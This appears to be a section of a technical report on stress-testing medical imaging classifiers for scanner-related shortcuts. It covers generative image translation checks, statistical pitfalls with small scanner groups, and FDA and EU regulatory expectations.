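A generator can fool the classifier by changing only the clues that the classifier uses. In PadChest, text appears on some images from one scanner and on none from the other. The generator correctly removed the text when it redrew those images for the other scanner, but a poor generator might do that and little else. As Islam and colleagues showed for brain scans, a classifier trained on original images can also miss scanner traces that a newly trained one finds. A stricter check would be to train a new classifier to distinguish redrawn images from real images of the target scanner. If it can do so for patients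 it was not trained on, the simulation is incomplete.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared three versions of the mammogram generator. A version with very little training fooled the classifier 49% of the time, the main version did so 77% of the time, and a version adjusted to fool a classifier did so 96% of the time. The error after changing an image to another scanner and back was 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, respectively, but the researchers judged that all three versions preserved the patient's anatomy well.

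The most successful version may not be the best one for a stress test. The researchers note that such adjustment can exaggerate attributes the generator was not meant to change. An earlier version of the study, *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), left this adjustment out because the classifier might pass on its own biases. A classifier used to train the generator also cannot serve as an independent check on it. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports a related problem in chest X-rays, where a common way of steering a generator to change the disease also shifted the patients' apparent race and sex.

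The most serious risk, as with redrawn AP and PA images, is that a simulated change also alters the disease. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) describes an experiment with generators that convert one type of brain MRI into another. Each was trained with a different proportion of tumour images in the target set, from 0% to 100%, and then converted the same 300 new scans. With CycleGAN, a popular method, a classifier diagnosed tumours in more of the converted scans as that proportion rose. If a generator made this mistake when imitating a scanner used mostly for sick patients, a scanner classifier might even rate the altered images as a better match for that scanner, since it may have learned to associate the disease with the machine.

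A stress test can also miss a diagnostic model's dependence on the scanner. According to the review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a CycleGAN generator learned to hide features of the original images in its output. If an image converted to a new scanner's style kept hidden traces of the old scanner, the model might respond to those traces and give the same diagnosis.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three checks. The scanner classifier measures *effectiveness*, which is whether the requested change happened. *Composition* is whether the image stays the same when no change is requested, and *reversibility* is whether changing the scanner and then changing it back restores the original. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image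 gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Developers therefore need all three checks, but none directly tests whether the disease stayed the same.

A disease classifier can test whether the disease in a generated image has changed, but less reliably than a view classifier can test the view. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses both to check generated chest X-rays. The classifier for view, AP or PA, had an AUC of 1.0. The one for whether the image showed any disease had an AUC of 0.93 and was 90% accurate on real images, so it could easily miss a small change in disease. Radiologists should also compare some pairs of real and generated images without knowing which is real.

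The best evidence for a simulation is that it predicts what happens on real images. Stammel and colleagues compared their generated images with simpler edits, such as changes to brightness, contrast or sharpness. For the pneumonia classifiers, results on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes in performance, compared with only 0.30 for changes to sharpness, the best of the simple edits. For mammograms, the correlation for generated images was 0.69. Simple edits can still show that a model is fragile, but passing them is weak evidence that it will work well on images from a new scanner, partly because developers often use the same edits in training.

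### Missing records, small groups and unknown signatures

Many images lack a record of the scanner or protocol. For the skin photographs, Drenkow and colleagues excluded every image with a missing value, which is safe only if the remaining images are similar to the excluded ones. In their analysis of intensive-care records, missing values were among the most detectable possible shortcuts. Developers should treat "not recorded" as a separate group and compare its disease rate with those of the other groups. If they fill gaps with a classifier's predictions, they should label those values as estimates.

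The worst group's score is hard to interpret when groups are small. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.72 on each of ten scanners, and each scanner is tested on 10 diseased and 190 healthy patients. The 95% interval for one scanner runs from about 0.54 to 0.90, and the worst of the ten scores will average about 0.58 by chance alone. A developer who reports the worst scanner without an interval could blame a machine that has no problem. Merging results from scanners of the same hardware model gives more precise scores but can hide a fault in one of them. Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped groups in the intensive-care data with fewer than 100 members.

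The accuracies of ten skin-disease networks varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, and D'Amour and colleagues used a *permutation test* to check whether small group sizes explained this. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and measured how much the accuracies varied in random groups of the same size. For one skin type with 798 images, only 3% of the shuffles produced as much variation as the real group. For another with 437 images, 29% did, so chance could easily explain that result. Developers could run the same test with scanner labels, though if they check many scanners, a few will look unusual by chance.

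Unknown signatures are harder to test for because developers can't tabulate a variable that wasn't recorded. Broad labels can help, since a site classifier can detect any difference between two hospitals, even one that nobody has listed, and a year classifier can reveal the effect of an unrecorded software update. Developers can also hide the diseased area, hold out a whole hospital, or look for images on which training runs disagree. These tests can find a problem without identifying its cause, and passing them does not prove that a model is free of shortcuts.

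### What regulators expect

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, covering data management, bias and transparency over the product's whole life. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early, and monitor the device after sale for problems such as drift, a gradual change in data or performance.

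In the European Union, manufacturers must support a device with clinical data that represent the intended patients and the environment of use, as Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* explains. For image-reading software, that environment reasonably includes the scanners at the hospitals that will use it. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including that training, validation and testing data be relevant. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need approval from an outside assessment body count as high-risk.

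Mondaq's *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations* notes that the Act requires manufacturers to validate accuracy and robustness but does not require additional clinical studies. Stress tests across scanners would be a natural way to provide evidence of robustness.

Representative data alone would not reveal every shortcut, because they preserve the usual link between machine and disease. In the worked example, the model that ranks by portability first would score highest on a representative sample of the hospital's X-rays. Manufacturers therefore need representative data to estimate how well a device will work in ordinary use, and stress tests to find out what would happen if the link between machine and disease changed. Monitoring after sale can detect such a change, but only if the hospital records which machine made each image and eventually confirms the diagnoses.
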